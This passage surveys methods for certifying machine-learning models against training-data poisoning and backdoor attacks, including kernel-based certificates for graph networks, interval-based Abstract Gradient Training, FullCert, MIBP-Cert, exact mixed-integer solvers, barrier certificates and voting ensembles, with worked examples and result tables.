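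A greedy search that removes points until a coefficient changes sign gives only an upper limit on how many removals are needed, and Moitra and Rohatgi's exact algorithm quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows. *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Freund and Hopkins, 2023) tested general-purpose optimisation solvers and, for special cases, exact greedy methods. These worked well with very few features, but with three or more it was still very difficult to rule out a small set of points whose removal would change the sign.

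*Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2024) went much further, certifying regressions from well-known economics studies with hundreds of features and tens of thousands of data points. Its certificates against removals were the first non-trivial ones for datasets with four or more dimensions. These results are compatible with the hardness results for least squares, which concern exact answers on the worst possible data. The proof that the paper's bounds are nearly tight relies on assumptions about how the data are distributed.

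### How a very wide network becomes a kernel method

A survey table in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) lists decision trees, nearest neighbours and naive Bayes as the only learners that previously had poisoning certificates based on their internal workings. The paper extends these certificates to neural networks by studying the limit in which each layer is infinitely wide.

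A network's gradient at an input describes how its output there responds to a small change in each weight. In a very wide network, individual weights barely move during training, so these gradients stay almost constant. A training step on example j then changes the output for example i in proportion to how closely their gradients align:

Q_ij = E[⟨∇f(x_i), ∇f(x_j)⟩]

Here E is the average over random starting weights. This measure of similarity is called the neural tangent kernel. In the infinite-width limit, training the network with a standard loss, the soft-margin loss, gives the same predictions as a support vector machine (SVM) that uses Q to compare examples. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, the prediction for a test input t is the sign of

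α₁y₁Q_t1 + α₂y₂Q_t2 + … + α_m y_m Q_tm

The number αᵢ is the influence of training example i. It lies between 0 and C, a setting the user chooses. A small C keeps the model simple but makes it fit the training data less closely.

This removes the training steps from the verification problem, so there are no intermediate weights to track. Flipping labels doesn't change Q, which depends only on the features and the network's architecture, so the verifier can calculate it once.

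### Writing label poisoning as one optimisation problem

The influences α still depend on the labels, so the problem is harder than for linear regression, but in an SVM they follow simple rules. An example that is classified correctly and lies outside the margin has an influence of 0, one that is inside the margin or misclassified has an influence of C, and only an example exactly on the margin can have a value in between.

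Sabanayagam and colleagues encode these rules in a mixed-integer linear program. It needs three on/off variables for each training example, one for the label and two for whether α is at 0 or C. Products such as αᵢyᵢ are not linear, but because yᵢ is either +1 or −1 and αᵢ has a known maximum, a few linear inequalities can force a new variable to equal the product exactly. The solver then looks for the labels that push the test input's score furthest towards the other class. The prediction is robust if the score keeps its sign under those labels; otherwise, they are a successful attack.

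When the attacker changes features instead, the entries of Q also become unknown. The program then multiplies two continuous unknowns, and this product has no such exact replacement. Gosch and colleagues use upper and lower bounds on the entries of Q, which makes their certificate sound but not complete. The certificate also covers backdoor attacks that change the features of the test input.

### What the exact answers revealed

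Sabanayagam and colleagues tested their method on graph neural networks, which classify each point, or node, in a network using its own features and those of the nodes it links to. One dataset, Cora-ML, consists of scientific papers connected by citations. For most experiments they kept its two largest classes, which contain 1,245 papers, and trained on only 20 labels.

The table shows the share of 50 test papers whose predictions are certain to stay the same, whether correct or not, under the one set of flips that is worst for the group as a whole. GCN is a standard graph network, SGC is a version without the non-linear step, and the last column gives results for a network that ignores the citations.

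| Flipped labels out of 20 | GCN | SGC | No citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.4% | 88.8% | 66.0% |
| 2 | 55.6% | 63.2% | 44.0% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 49.6% | 40.0% |
| 4 | 43.6% | 46.0% | 38.8% |
| 5 | 43.6% | 45.2% | 37.6% |
| 6 | 41.6% | 42.0% | 34.4% |
| 10 | 8.4% | 8.4% | 17.2% |

The damage almost stops growing between three and six flips. Sabanayagam and her co-authors found similar plateaus on other datasets and don't know the cause. Perhaps a few flips are enough to make the model put nearly everything in one class. Predictions already in that class wouldn't change, and reversing them would require many more flips. This explanation would fit a plateau slightly below 50%, but nobody appears to have tested it.

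The results are much worse for individual papers. With four flips, an attacker can change the prediction for any single paper they target, although no one set of four flips changes much more than half of the group's predictions. Because the method is exact, these failures are real weaknesses of the infinitely wide network.

Exact results also allow fair comparisons between architectures, whereas with an incomplete method one network may score lower only because its proof is looser. On Cora-ML, a graph network called APPNP correctly classified 79.1% of test papers with a certificate against one flip, compared with 22.7% for the network that didn't use citations. The most robust graph network varied by dataset, but using the links generally helped against small attacks.

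### How far the exact method reaches

Certifying one prediction on the two-class datasets took seconds to minutes. Certifying a whole group took 4.2 hours on average, and up to three days. Sabanayagam and colleagues regard trying every set of labels as infeasible beyond one or two flips, but this seems too pessimistic for their smallest problems. There are only 60,460 ways to flip up to six of 20 labels, and training an SVM on 20 examples takes roughly a millisecond, so a computer could try them all in about a minute. With 40 labels and up to 12 flips, there are about nine billion possibilities, so the solver is much more useful.

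The largest exact experiments used Citeseer, another citation dataset, with six classes and 120 labels. A GCN classified 66% of test papers correctly, but only 10.7% were both correct and robust to one flipped label, and none were robust to two. Checking each paper took between one and 30 minutes. A faster, incomplete method gave the same results for GCN and results at most 0.6 percentage points lower for SGC. On seven-class Cora-ML, only the incomplete method was practical, at about 20 minutes per paper.

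Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, put the limit of the exact method at 100 to 200 training labels, while the smallest dataset in their own experiments has 633. They instead certify a vote among many graph networks. On two-class Cora-ML with 5% of labels flipped, the exact kernel method certified 68.7% of test papers and the vote certified 66.5%. With 10% flipped, the kernel method certified 32.6% and the vote 36.2%. The vote's incomplete certificate can beat the exact one because the two apply to different learners, and the vote may be the more robust learner.

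### When the influences stop changing

The on/off variables for α become unnecessary if C is small enough. Mohgaonkar and colleagues add up the absolute values in each row of Q and require C to be at most 1 divided by the largest total. The model's score for each training example then stays between −1 and 1, whatever the labels. No example can have a margin above 1, so the SVM's optimality conditions allow every αᵢ to equal C.

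The prediction then depends only on the sign of

y₁Q_t1 + y₂Q_t2 + … + y_m Q_tm

This works like a nearest-neighbours vote in which every training example votes and closer ones count for more. Suppose the terms are 4, 3, 3, 2, −2 and −1, which add up to 9. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its term, so flipping the first label reduces the total to 1, and flipping the second as well reduces it to −5. The tolerance is therefore one flip. With two classes, flipping the largest terms first always finds the smallest successful attack. Mohgaonkar and colleagues prove that a single model with more than two classes can also be certified exactly in polynomial time.

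On CIFAR-10, they could still certify some correct predictions against 1,000 flipped labels, 2% of the training set. But that experiment used a very simple network with one hidden layer and no non-linear step, so its kernel measures only linear similarity. A separate network, which the team took from Levine and Feizi, does most of the image recognition. It was trained without labels, so a label-flipping attacker can't influence it. The small C can also reduce accuracy on clean data. Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe the accuracy as competitive, whereas Gosch and colleagues count the loss as a limitation.

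Kernel regression, which corresponds to training a wide network with a squared-error loss, has the same advantage at any value of its regularization parameter, which plays a role similar to C. As in ordinary linear regression, the weights on the labels depend only on the features. But calculating those weights requires the similarity between every pair of training examples, and for a single model the team did this only for images of the digits 1 and 7.

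### From infinite width to a real network

All these kernel certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks. For a finite network whose narrowest layer has width w, Sabanayagam and colleagues cite a bound on how far its output can differ from that of the SVM. The difference is at most of order

ln(w)/√w

with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as w grows. The probability comes from the network's random starting weights, and the certificate does not refer to one particular set of them.

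To transfer a certificate to a finite network, the difference between the network's and the SVM's outputs must be smaller than the SVM's worst score over all allowed label flips. For instance, if the worst score is 0.2 and the outputs differ by at most 0.1, the finite network's prediction can't change sign either. But if they might differ by 0.3, the network's prediction could change even though the SVM's doesn't. Sabanayagam and her co-authors describe the certificate as incomplete for networks that are not wide enough, but in this case it may also be unsound.

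Nobody can currently use the bound to check this condition for a given network, because it contains constants that the underlying theory doesn't specify. The difference also shrinks slowly. Increasing the width from 1,000 to one million reduces ln(w)/√w only from about 0.22 to 0.014. In a more detailed version of the bound, the constants depend on the network's depth and how far its weights move during training. The certificates therefore hold with high probability for "sufficiently wide" networks, but the theory does not yet give a sufficient width.

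## How far does verification reach when a neural network is trained by gradient descent?

Without the infinite-width shortcut, a verifier has to follow a network's weights through training. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) introduced Abstract Gradient Training (AGT), which does this by keeping an interval of possible values for each weight. If every network with weights inside the final intervals assigns a test input to the same class, that prediction is robust.

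Ordinary training by gradient descent starts from random weights and works through the data in batches. For each example in a batch, the software computes a gradient, which describes how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly. It averages the gradients over the batch, multiplies the average by a number called the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights. One pass through all the data is called an epoch.

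### One training step with intervals

AGT repeats each part of this step on intervals:

1. It runs every example in the batch through the network with interval arithmetic, which gives a range for each neuron and each output.
2. It works backwards from the outputs to a range for each example's gradient. It does this once for the example as observed, where the only uncertainty comes from the weights, and once for the case in which the attacker has changed the example too.
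3. It combines these ranges into a range for the average gradient, allowing for n poisoned examples.
4. It updates both ends of each weight's interval.

For the third part, let Uᵢ be the highest gradient that example i could have if the attacker leaves it alone, and Vᵢ the highest it could have if the attacker changes it. In a batch of b examples, the highest possible average is

(U₁ + … + U_b + the n largest values of Vᵢ − Uᵢ) / b

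The lowest average follows in the same way. With learning rate α, the update is

new lower end = old lower end − α × highest average gradient

new upper end = old upper end − α × lowest average gradient

This version covers label flips and bounded feature changes. If the attacker's examples must be removed instead, dropping the n examples with the lowest gradients and averaging the rest gives the highest average.

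AGT has to change the training algorithm to handle arbitrary substitution, because a substituted example can have a gradient of any size and no finite interval would cover it. It clips every gradient at a fixed limit, κ, and assumes that the gradient of each substituted example reaches that limit. The certificate therefore applies only to a model trained with the same clipping.

### Two steps worked through

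Suppose a model has one weight, w, and predicts w·x. Its four training examples have inputs x of 1, 1, 2 and 2, and each label y equals its input, so the best weight is 1. Training starts at w = 0, with a learning rate of 0.1 and all four examples in one batch. The attacker may change one label by up to 0.5. The loss is squared error, so each example's gradient is 2(wx − y)x.

In the first step, the weight is known. The gradients are −2, −2, −8 and −8, which average −5. Changing a label by 0.5 changes its gradient by 1 if the input is 1, and by 2 if the input is 2. A single label change can therefore move the average by at most 2/4 = 0.5, which keeps it between −5.5 and −4.5. The new weight is between 0.45 and 0.55, and an attacker could achieve either extreme.

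In the second step, the weight is uncertain before the attacker does anything more. An example with input 1 now has a gradient between −1.1 and −0.9, and one with input 2 between −4.4 and −3.6. The average is between −2.75 and −2.25, or between −3.25 and −1.75 with the changed label. AGT combines the extremes:

lower end: 0.45 + 0.1 × 1.75 = 0.625

upper end: 0.55 + 0.1 × 3.25 = 0.875

The true range is only 0.675 to 0.825. The largest upward step, 0.325, occurs at a weight of 0.45, but AGT adds it to 0.55. Real training corrects a weight that is too low by giving it a larger upward step. AGT doesn't account for this, so the error compounds, as in the earlier example of a shrinking weight.

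| Training steps | True width of the range | Width of AGT's interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 1.32 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 11.33 |

After ten steps, no attack the threat model allows can move the weight outside the range 0.9 to 1.1, but AGT's interval runs from about −4.7 to 6.7.

AGT loses precision in two further ways on networks with many weights. It picks the n most harmful examples separately for each weight, although a real attacker has to choose one set of examples for all the weights. It also gives the attacker a new budget in every batch. With a budget of five and 200 batches, the analysis allows for up to 1,000 changes, but the certificate guarantees robustness only to five changes in the whole dataset, because all five might fall in one batch.

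Bounding a network's output with linear functions instead of constants can reduce some of the looseness. Sosnin and colleagues did this by adapting CROWN, an existing method for test-time verification. It gave narrower intervals than interval arithmetic in deeper networks but could give looser ones in wide, shallow networks, so they compute both and keep the tighter bound.

### What Abstract Gradient Training has certified

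The main experiments use large batches and very short training runs.

| Task | Examples in dataset | What AGT followed through training | Batch size | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity use | 2,049,280 | Small networks, usually one hidden layer of 50 neurons | usually 10,000 | 1 |
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | A linear model | 60,000 | 3 |
| Retinal scans | 97,477 | The dense part of a small image network | 6,000 | 2 |
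| Steering angles | 31,573 | The dense layers of a driving network | 10,000 | 2 |

For the digits, one batch holds the whole training set, so three epochs are three training steps. In the two fine-tuning tasks, the layers that process the images were trained earlier, on data that the researchers assume is clean, and stay fixed during fine-tuning. The certificates therefore do not cover poison in that earlier data.

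The electricity experiment comes closest to training a whole network from scratch, with about 200 steps. The task is to predict a number, so the certificate gives an upper bound on the average squared error. This bound remained informative even when the attacker could slightly change all 10,000 records in every batch, and therefore the entire dataset.

The same experiment shows how training choices affect the certificate. With 100 poisoned records per batch and feature changes of up to 0.01, wider and deeper networks both got weaker guarantees. Larger batches helped because the same 100 records were then a smaller share of each average. With a higher learning rate, the model learned faster, but the guarantee also deteriorated faster. Longer training generally weakens the guarantee, because each step widens the intervals. Sosnin and colleagues write that useful guarantees often require larger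 batches or fewer epochs than people normally choose. A user may therefore have to accept a less accurate model to get a certificate, even though the method doesn't formally require any change to training.

The retinal network separates normal scans from abnormal ones. The researchers first trained it without scans of drusen, a kind of deposit in the eye, and then fine-tuned it on batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed drusen and could be poisoned. If the attacker could alter about 500 scans by more than 0.02 per pixel, the certified accuracy fell below the network's accuracy before fine-tuning, so it would have been safer not to fine-tune. If the attacker could change only labels, this happened at about 600 scans, or 20% of the drusen scans in a batch.

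Guarantees against backdoor attacks were weaker. Even with no poisoned training data, changes of 0.009 to the test scans pushed certified accuracy below 50%.

Label flips are usually harder to certify than small feature changes in classification, because a flipped label is a large change. On the half-moons dataset, which consists of artificial points in two interlocking crescents, five label flips produced intervals about as wide as those from 200 slightly altered examples. AGT also does worse with many classes, because the usual loss function for such tasks has especially loose interval bounds.

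For the ten-class digits, Sosnin and colleagues therefore compressed each image to 32 numbers and used a linear model. The compression is safe because the attacker can change only labels. AGT certified more than randomised smoothing, a method that adds random noise to the labels, but only for small numbers of label flips. Levine and Feizi's vote of 3,000 models gave better guarantees for every number of flips, but took about 20 hours to compute, compared with a few seconds for AGT.

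AGT's main advantage is its speed. Its developers say it typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training, which is roughly true for three of the four tasks. A step took 0.25 seconds instead of 0.12 on the electricity data, 1.6 instead of 1.1 on the digits, and 53 instead of 42 on the steering data. But on the retinal scans it took 0.96 seconds instead of 0.10, almost ten times as long.

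Some of AGT's intervals are probably far too wide. In one test on the electricity data, an attacker altered 2,000 records in each batch to push chosen weights in chosen directions. The weights stayed close to their clean values throughout training, while the intervals covered a much larger region. The attack was simple and altered randomly chosen records, so a better one might have moved the weights further.

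### FullCert and MIBP-Cert

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024) developed a similar interval method, *FullCert*, at about the same time. It assumes that the attacker can change every training example, but each feature by at most a small amount ε. It can also account for changes to the test input. Like AGT, it can never narrow a weight's interval during training, because subtracting one interval from another adds their widths.

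*MIBP-Cert*, by the same researchers (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024), avoids this by expressing a complete training step, including the final subtraction, as an optimisation problem. A solver finds the smallest and largest value each weight could have after the step. In the one-weight example above, this would give the correct range of 0.675 to 0.825 after the second step.

The solver can also track how the values of different neurons are related. In one of their examples, two inputs x₁ and x₂ are each between 0 and 2. One neuron computes x₁ + x₂, another computes x₁ − x₂, and both set negative results to zero. The output is the second neuron's value minus the first's. Interval arithmetic puts the first neuron between 0 and 4 and the second between 0 and 2, so it bounds the output between −4 and 2. The optimisation method finds the tighter upper limit of 0, which holds because x₂ is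 never negative and so the second neuron can't exceed the first.

The table compares certified accuracy when all training examples may change. The Iris and breast-cancer models are small networks with two layers.

| Dataset | Largest change per feature | FullCert | MIBP-Cert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.001 | 82.2% | 82.0% |
| Half-moons | 0.01 | 71.5% | 81.4% |
| Iris, two classes | 0.1 | 88% | 100% |
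| Iris, two classes | 0.3 | 20% | 40% |
| Iris, three classes | 0.02 | 64% | 68% |
| Breast cancer | 0.001 | 83% | 94% |
| Breast cancer | 0.01 | 38% | 51% |

AGT did about as well as FullCert on half-moons, with 82.3% and 69.0%. When the changes are very small, all three methods certify nearly the same share, and the extra precision matters only once the intervals can widen.

MIBP-Cert can also model more specific kinds of uncertainty. Lorenz and colleagues applied it to a health survey of 714 adults over 50, some of whom had skipped the mental health questions. They let each missing answer take any valid value and certified 98.6% of test predictions. When they instead assumed that respondents might have overstated their mental health by one level, the share fell to 91.5%. The model was right for only 56.3% of test inputs, so many of these certificates apply to wrong predictions.

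MIBP-Cert's precision takes a lot of computation. For a model with m weights, it must solve 2m optimisation problems at every training step, and each may involve many combinations of on/off choices. In the first two steps of one experiment, the solver examined four branches with batches of ten examples and ε = 0.01, but 174,552 with batches of 100 and ε = 0.1. Large batches tighten AGT's guarantees but make MIBP-Cert's optimisation problems harder.

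### Why exact single steps are not enough

MIBP-Cert analyses each training step exactly, but between steps it keeps only one interval per weight. Lorenz and colleagues argue that the method prevents the runaway growth seen with interval arithmetic, and report observing no divergence. Their argument assumes a convex loss, which neural networks generally don't have. Even with a convex loss, separate intervals can keep growing.

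In a linear regression with three correlated features, each gradient step can replace a weight by 0.5 times itself minus 0.3 times the sum of the other two, plus a constant. Any real deviation from the clean weights then shrinks by at least 20% per step. But a verifier that tracks only how far each weight can be from its clean value, say r, must allow for a deviation of 0.5r + 0.3r + 0.3r = 1.1r after the next step. Its intervals therefore grow by 10% per step, even though it solves each step exactly. This happens because the intervals include combinations of weights that training can't produce, and the bounds for the next step must cover those combinations too.

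Sosnin and colleagues measured how much this matters by analysing several steps together. They trained a model with ten weights for 14 steps on 128 half-moons examples, one of which could have its label flipped. The table gives the total width of the ten final intervals.

| Method | Total width | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 339.7 | 2.2 seconds |
| Exact, one step at a time | 198.5 | 290 seconds |
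| Exact, five steps at a time | 52.2 | about 15 hours |
| Exact, all 14 steps together | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

Solving each step exactly on its own removes about 40% of the width, while solving all the steps together removes 95%. Solving five steps at a time was much slower than solving them all together, perhaps because each new group starts from uncertain weights, whereas the full version starts from known ones.

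Only 128 labels could be flipped, so the researchers could also retrain the model for every possible attack. At least one flip reached each end of each exact interval, which confirms that the intervals were as narrow as possible. A few robust test inputs still got no certificate, because the intervals don't record which values of the ten weights occur together. Retraining this tiny model 128 times would have been much faster than any of the exact methods, which become useful only when there are too many possible attacks to try or when the attacker can change continuous features.

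### One optimisation problem for the whole of training

The exact method that Sosnin and colleagues published in 2026 replaces the intervals between steps with a single mixed-integer quadratic program that covers the attack, the training and the test. A binary variable for each training example records whether the attacker changes it, and the sum of these variables cannot exceed the attacker's budget. Other variables represent the changed data, the weights after each step, the state of each ReLU and the final prediction for each test input, and constraints make them follow the rules of training. The program is quadratic because it multiplies unknown weights by unknown inputs. In the main version, the solver searches for the values that cause the most test errors.

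The solver first makes the problem easier by letting the on/off variables take fractional values, as if the attacker could flip half a label, and by replacing the products with looser linear limits. This gives the attacker more freedom than the real threat model, so the worst damage in the easier problem is an upper limit, called a dual bound, on the damage any real attack can do. The solver then splits the problem in two, for example by assuming in one branch that the attacker flips a certain label and in the other that they don't. It keeps splitting, and discards any branch whose upper limit is no higher than the damage from an attack it has already found.

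A solution that satisfies all the original constraints is called feasible and describes a poisoned training set that an attacker could use. Suppose the test set has 40 inputs, the best attack so far causes 10 errors, and the dual bound is 14 errors. The worst possible attack then leaves the accuracy between 65% and 75%, and the certificate is 65%.

The tests all used models with a single linear layer:

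| Dataset | Training examples | Test examples | Features used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, two classes | 80 | 20 | 4 |
| Half-moons | 100 | 40 | 9 |
| Diabetes | 320 | 89 | 10 |

On the Half-moons dataset, the solver could handle five label flips within an hour, but not six. There are about 79 million ways to flip up to five of 100 labels, so brute force would need about 22,000 retrainings per second to finish in the same time. Allowing a sixth flip raises the number of combinations to about 1.3 billion. The solver's advantage over brute force is therefore modest for label flips on a model this small, though it can also handle feature changes, which brute force can't.

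The existing incomplete methods, including AGT and MIBP-Cert, certified 0% of test inputs in these experiments. MIBP-Cert reached 81.4% on half-moons, but there the attacker could only shift features by 0.01. Sosnin and colleagues attribute the zeros to the small datasets. One flipped label in a batch of 20 changes the average gradient far more than one in a batch of 10,000, so the intervals widen quickly. A sound method can therefore return nothing useful even for a model simple enough to analyse exactly.

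The exact method also finds attacks that a human might not think of. On the diabetes data, where the model predicts how far the disease will progress, the attacker could change 50 labels by up to 0.5 each and tried to keep the training loss high throughout. The optimal attack made the loss swing up and down instead of settling.

Much of the work went into giving the solver tighter initial bounds. In the Iris experiment, the attacker could replace eight of the 80 examples with anything in a given range. A direct formulation has to treat all 80 as potentially arbitrary, which loosens the bounds on every gradient. The researchers instead calculated gradients for the 80 original examples and for eight separate attacker examples, and let the solver choose which to swap. This made the dual bound improve faster but hardly helped the solver find attacks, which came from the retraining search mentioned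 earlier.

### Guarantees from sampled training runs

Barrier certificates take a different approach, which comes from control theory. Engineers use them to show that a system, such as a robot, can never move from a safe starting state into a dangerous one. For training, the state is the current set of weights, and the dangerous states are the final weights that cause an unacceptable error. The verifier looks for a function B of the weights with three properties:

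- B is zero or negative at the start of training.
- B is positive for all dangerous final weights.
- No allowed training step can take B from zero or below to a positive value.

If all three properties hold, no poisoned training run can end in a dangerous state. The verifier only needs to describe a boundary that training can't cross, not all the reachable weights. But proving the third property means considering every allowed change to the data and all the weights on the safe side of the boundary, which is again very hard when the model is a neural network.

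Taheri and colleagues avoid this by learning the function from sampled training runs and giving a guarantee with a stated confidence. A simple calculation, which is not their actual bound, illustrates such a guarantee. Suppose someone fixes a function B and then tests it on 1,000 new, randomly chosen poisoned training runs. If none crosses the boundary, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of all runs chosen the same way would cross it. If the function was learned from those same 1,000 runs, the guarantee has to be weaker, because the function may fit them by luck.

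A proof would rule out every allowed attack, however rare. The half-moons problem with up to five label flips has 79 million possible training sets, so 0.3% of them is still about 238,000, and an attacker could search for one of these instead of choosing at random. More random samples reduce the fraction that might be harmful, but only checking every set could bring it to zero. Sampling requires only the ability to train the model, though, so the size of the network matters much less than it does for an exact solver.

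### What the proofs assume

Like AGT, FullCert, MIBP-Cert and the exact method assume that the initial weights and the data order are fixed. The attacker may know the random seed that determines both, but the defender can't change it without losing the guarantee. If a company retrains its model every night with a new seed, the certificate for Monday's model doesn't apply to Tuesday's, even if the data are the same.

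In principle, AGT could start with intervals wide enough to include several sets of initial weights, but Sosnin and colleagues say that relaxing the assumptions this way makes the method slower and the guarantees weaker. This is especially difficult for neural networks because different weights can represent the same function. Suppose two hidden neurons have outgoing weights of 3 and −3 with one seed, and another seed produces the same network with the neurons swapped. To cover both cases, the interval for each weight must run from −3 to 3, so the intervals also include a network in which both weights are zero and neither neuron has any effect.

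These analyses fix the order of the examples, so removing one leaves the others in their original batches and makes one batch smaller. Ordinary software that reads a shortened file would usually move each later example forward by one place, which changes every later batch. A certificate against removals doesn't cover training with such software unless the software keeps the remaining examples in their original places.

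The learning rate, batch size and number of steps must not depend on the poisoned data either. People often choose these settings by comparing results on held-out examples, or stop training when those results no longer improve. An attacker who can influence the held-out examples may therefore change the settings and thus the model, just as a poisoned example can change K in a nearest-neighbours classifier. Earlier processing, such as compressing the digit images or pre-training the retinal network, must also not depend on the poisoned data.

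Finally, the proofs treat weights as exact real numbers, while computers round them. Rounding errors are usually tiny, but they can build up over many steps. Some operations on graphics processors also add numbers in a different order each time, so two training runs with the same seed may not give exactly the same model. A certificate with a wide margin between the classes would probably still hold, but one with a narrow margin might not.

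## Can the learner be redesigned so that a certificate is cheap?

A verifier for ordinary gradient descent has to track how one poisoned example affects every later training step. This is unnecessary if the learner limits each example's influence by design. Certifying the learner then takes only a count or a short calculation, even if it contains deep networks that no verifier can analyse.

### A vote among models that share no data

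Levine and Feizi's Deep Partition Aggregation divides the training set into k parts, trains a separate model on each, and predicts the class that gets the most votes. Each example's part depends only on its content. For an image, the learner adds up the pixel values, divides the sum by k and uses the remainder as the part's number. Inserting or deleting an image therefore changes one part and at most one vote. If the learner instead assigned images to parts in rotation, one extra image at the start would move all the others to new parts and could change every model.

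Suppose 250 models vote on a photograph, with 180 votes for "cat", 40 for "dog" and 30 spread over other classes. At worst, each poisoned example turns a cat vote into a dog vote, which narrows the lead of 140 by two. After 69 changes, cat still wins by 111 to 109. After 70, both have 110 votes. The learner breaks ties in favour of the class that comes first in its list, so the certificate covers 70 changes if cat is listed before dog, and 69 otherwise. In general,

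certified budget = (winner's votes − runner-up's votes − t) / 2, rounded down

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if not.

This argument doesn't require analyzing training, because it assumes the attacker fully controls any model whose data they touch. The model can be of any type and train for any number of steps. Training only has to be deterministic, so that the same part always produces the same model. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples in each part before training and fix the random seeds.

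The table shows their results for handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images are still both correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Models | Training images per model | Accuracy of one voter | Accuracy of the vote | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
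| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

For comparison, a single network of the design used here, trained on all the data, reached about 99.5% accuracy on MNIST and 91% on CIFAR-10 in the paper that introduced the design. Other single networks have exceeded 98% on the traffic signs.

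A vote can be much more accurate than the individual models. The MNIST models, trained on 20 digits each, are wrong about half the time, but their errors are spread over nine wrong classes, so the right class usually still gets the most votes. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 250 models leaves each with 200 photographs, which are too few to learn much from, and lowers both the accuracy and the typical certificate.

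Certificates are much larger if the attacker can change only labels. The images can then be trusted, so all the models can share features learned from the whole training set without labels. On CIFAR-10, a vote of 50 models certifies half of the test images against 25 label flips, at 90.9% accuracy. With 250 models it certifies half against 124 flips, and with 1,000 against 392, at 89.0% accuracy. A vote of k models can't certify more than k/2 flips this way, because the winning class can't lead by more than k votes. The first two results are at or just below that ceiling, so they are limited by the number of models rather than by disagreement among them.

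### Getting more out of the votes

The basic certificate assumes that every poisoned example affects a model that votes for the winner. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) makes this worst case less likely by sharing data among the models in a fixed pattern. The method divides the training set into k × d parts and uses each part to train d of k × d models. With k = 50 and d = 16, there are 800 models, each still trained on 2% of the data, and each example reaches 16 of them.

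The verifier can look up how those 16 models voted. Suppose 12 chose cat, two chose dog and two chose something else. If the attacker makes all 16 vote for dog, cat's lead over dog shrinks by 2 for each cat voter, by 1 for each of the two others, and not at all for the two that already chose dog. The total is 26, compared with 32 if all 16 had chosen cat. The verifier does this calculation for every small part and assumes that the attacker picks the most damaging ones.

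The next table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The two finite aggregation columns use d = 32 and d = 16.

| Insertions or deletions | 50 models | Finite aggregation, 1,600 models | 250 models | Finite aggregation, 4,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean accuracy) | 70.2% | 70.4% | 55.8% | 55.9% |
| 10 | 46.4% | 50.3% | 44.3% | 46.5% |
| 20 | 19.4% | 19.9% | 34.0% | 37.6% |
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 13.6% | 15.8% |

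The gains here are at most about four percentage points and require 16 or 32 times as much training. Accuracy on clean data hardly changes, because each model still trains on the same amount of data.

Another improvement takes less computation and uses information that an ordinary vote discards. A network gives every class a score, so a model that votes for "bird" also scores cat and dog, usually one higher than the other. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round in which every model votes for whichever of the two leading classes it scores higher.

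Suppose 101 models cast 45 votes for cat, 40 for dog and 16 for other classes. In a plain vote, cat's lead of five withstands two changes. If 13 of the 16 other models prefer cat to dog, cat wins a run-off between the two by 58 to 43, and this lead withstands seven changes. The certificate must also rule out two less direct attacks, pushing cat out in the first round and helping a third class replace dog and then beat cat. Both would take far more than seven changes here.

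Run-offs raised certified accuracy by up to 4.8 points on MNIST, 4.7 on CIFAR-10 and 3.5 on the traffic signs compared with finite aggregation alone. In some cases, a run-off among the original k models did better than finite aggregation, which took about 32 times as much training. Run-offs sometimes slightly reduce accuracy on clean data.

### Random samples

Bagging trains each model on a small random sample of the training set. The samples can overlap, so one poisoned example may reach several models, but most samples miss it. If 1% of the examples are poisoned and each model trains on 30 random examples, the chance that a sample contains no poison is 0.99^30, or 74%. At worst, the attacker controls the other 26% of possible models. The attacker can then move 26 percentage points of the vote from the winning class to the runner-up, so the prediction is safe if the winning class leads by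 more than 52 points.

These percentages refer to all possible samples, which are far too many to train on, so the defender trains perhaps a thousand models and estimates the percentages from their votes, with a margin for sampling error. The certificate therefore holds only with a stated probability, such as 99.9%.

The 0.1% is the chance that the defender was unlucky with the samples and overestimated the lead. If the lead was not overestimated, the certificate covers every attack in the threat model, however rare. With the barrier certificates learned from sampled training runs, by contrast, the probability concerns the attacks themselves. But each new input to a deployed model needs its own estimate, and Wang and colleagues point out that the total chance of a false certificate grows with the number of inputs.

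They also find that random samples give weaker certificates in practice. On CIFAR-10, partition aggregation certifies over 46% of test images against 10 poisoned examples and about 34% against 20, with a different number of models for each result. Methods using random samples certified below 40% and 25%, respectively, although under a somewhat broader threat model.

### Random noise

Randomised smoothing adds noise to the data and predicts the class that the model would output most often over all possible noise. A small change by the attacker then makes little difference, because the noise could have produced the same change.

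Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues applied this to labels in 2020. Their learner flips every training label with probability q. If p is an upper limit on the probability that the noisy learner chooses the other class, the prediction withstands r flips as long as

r ≤ ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) ln(q / (1 − q)))

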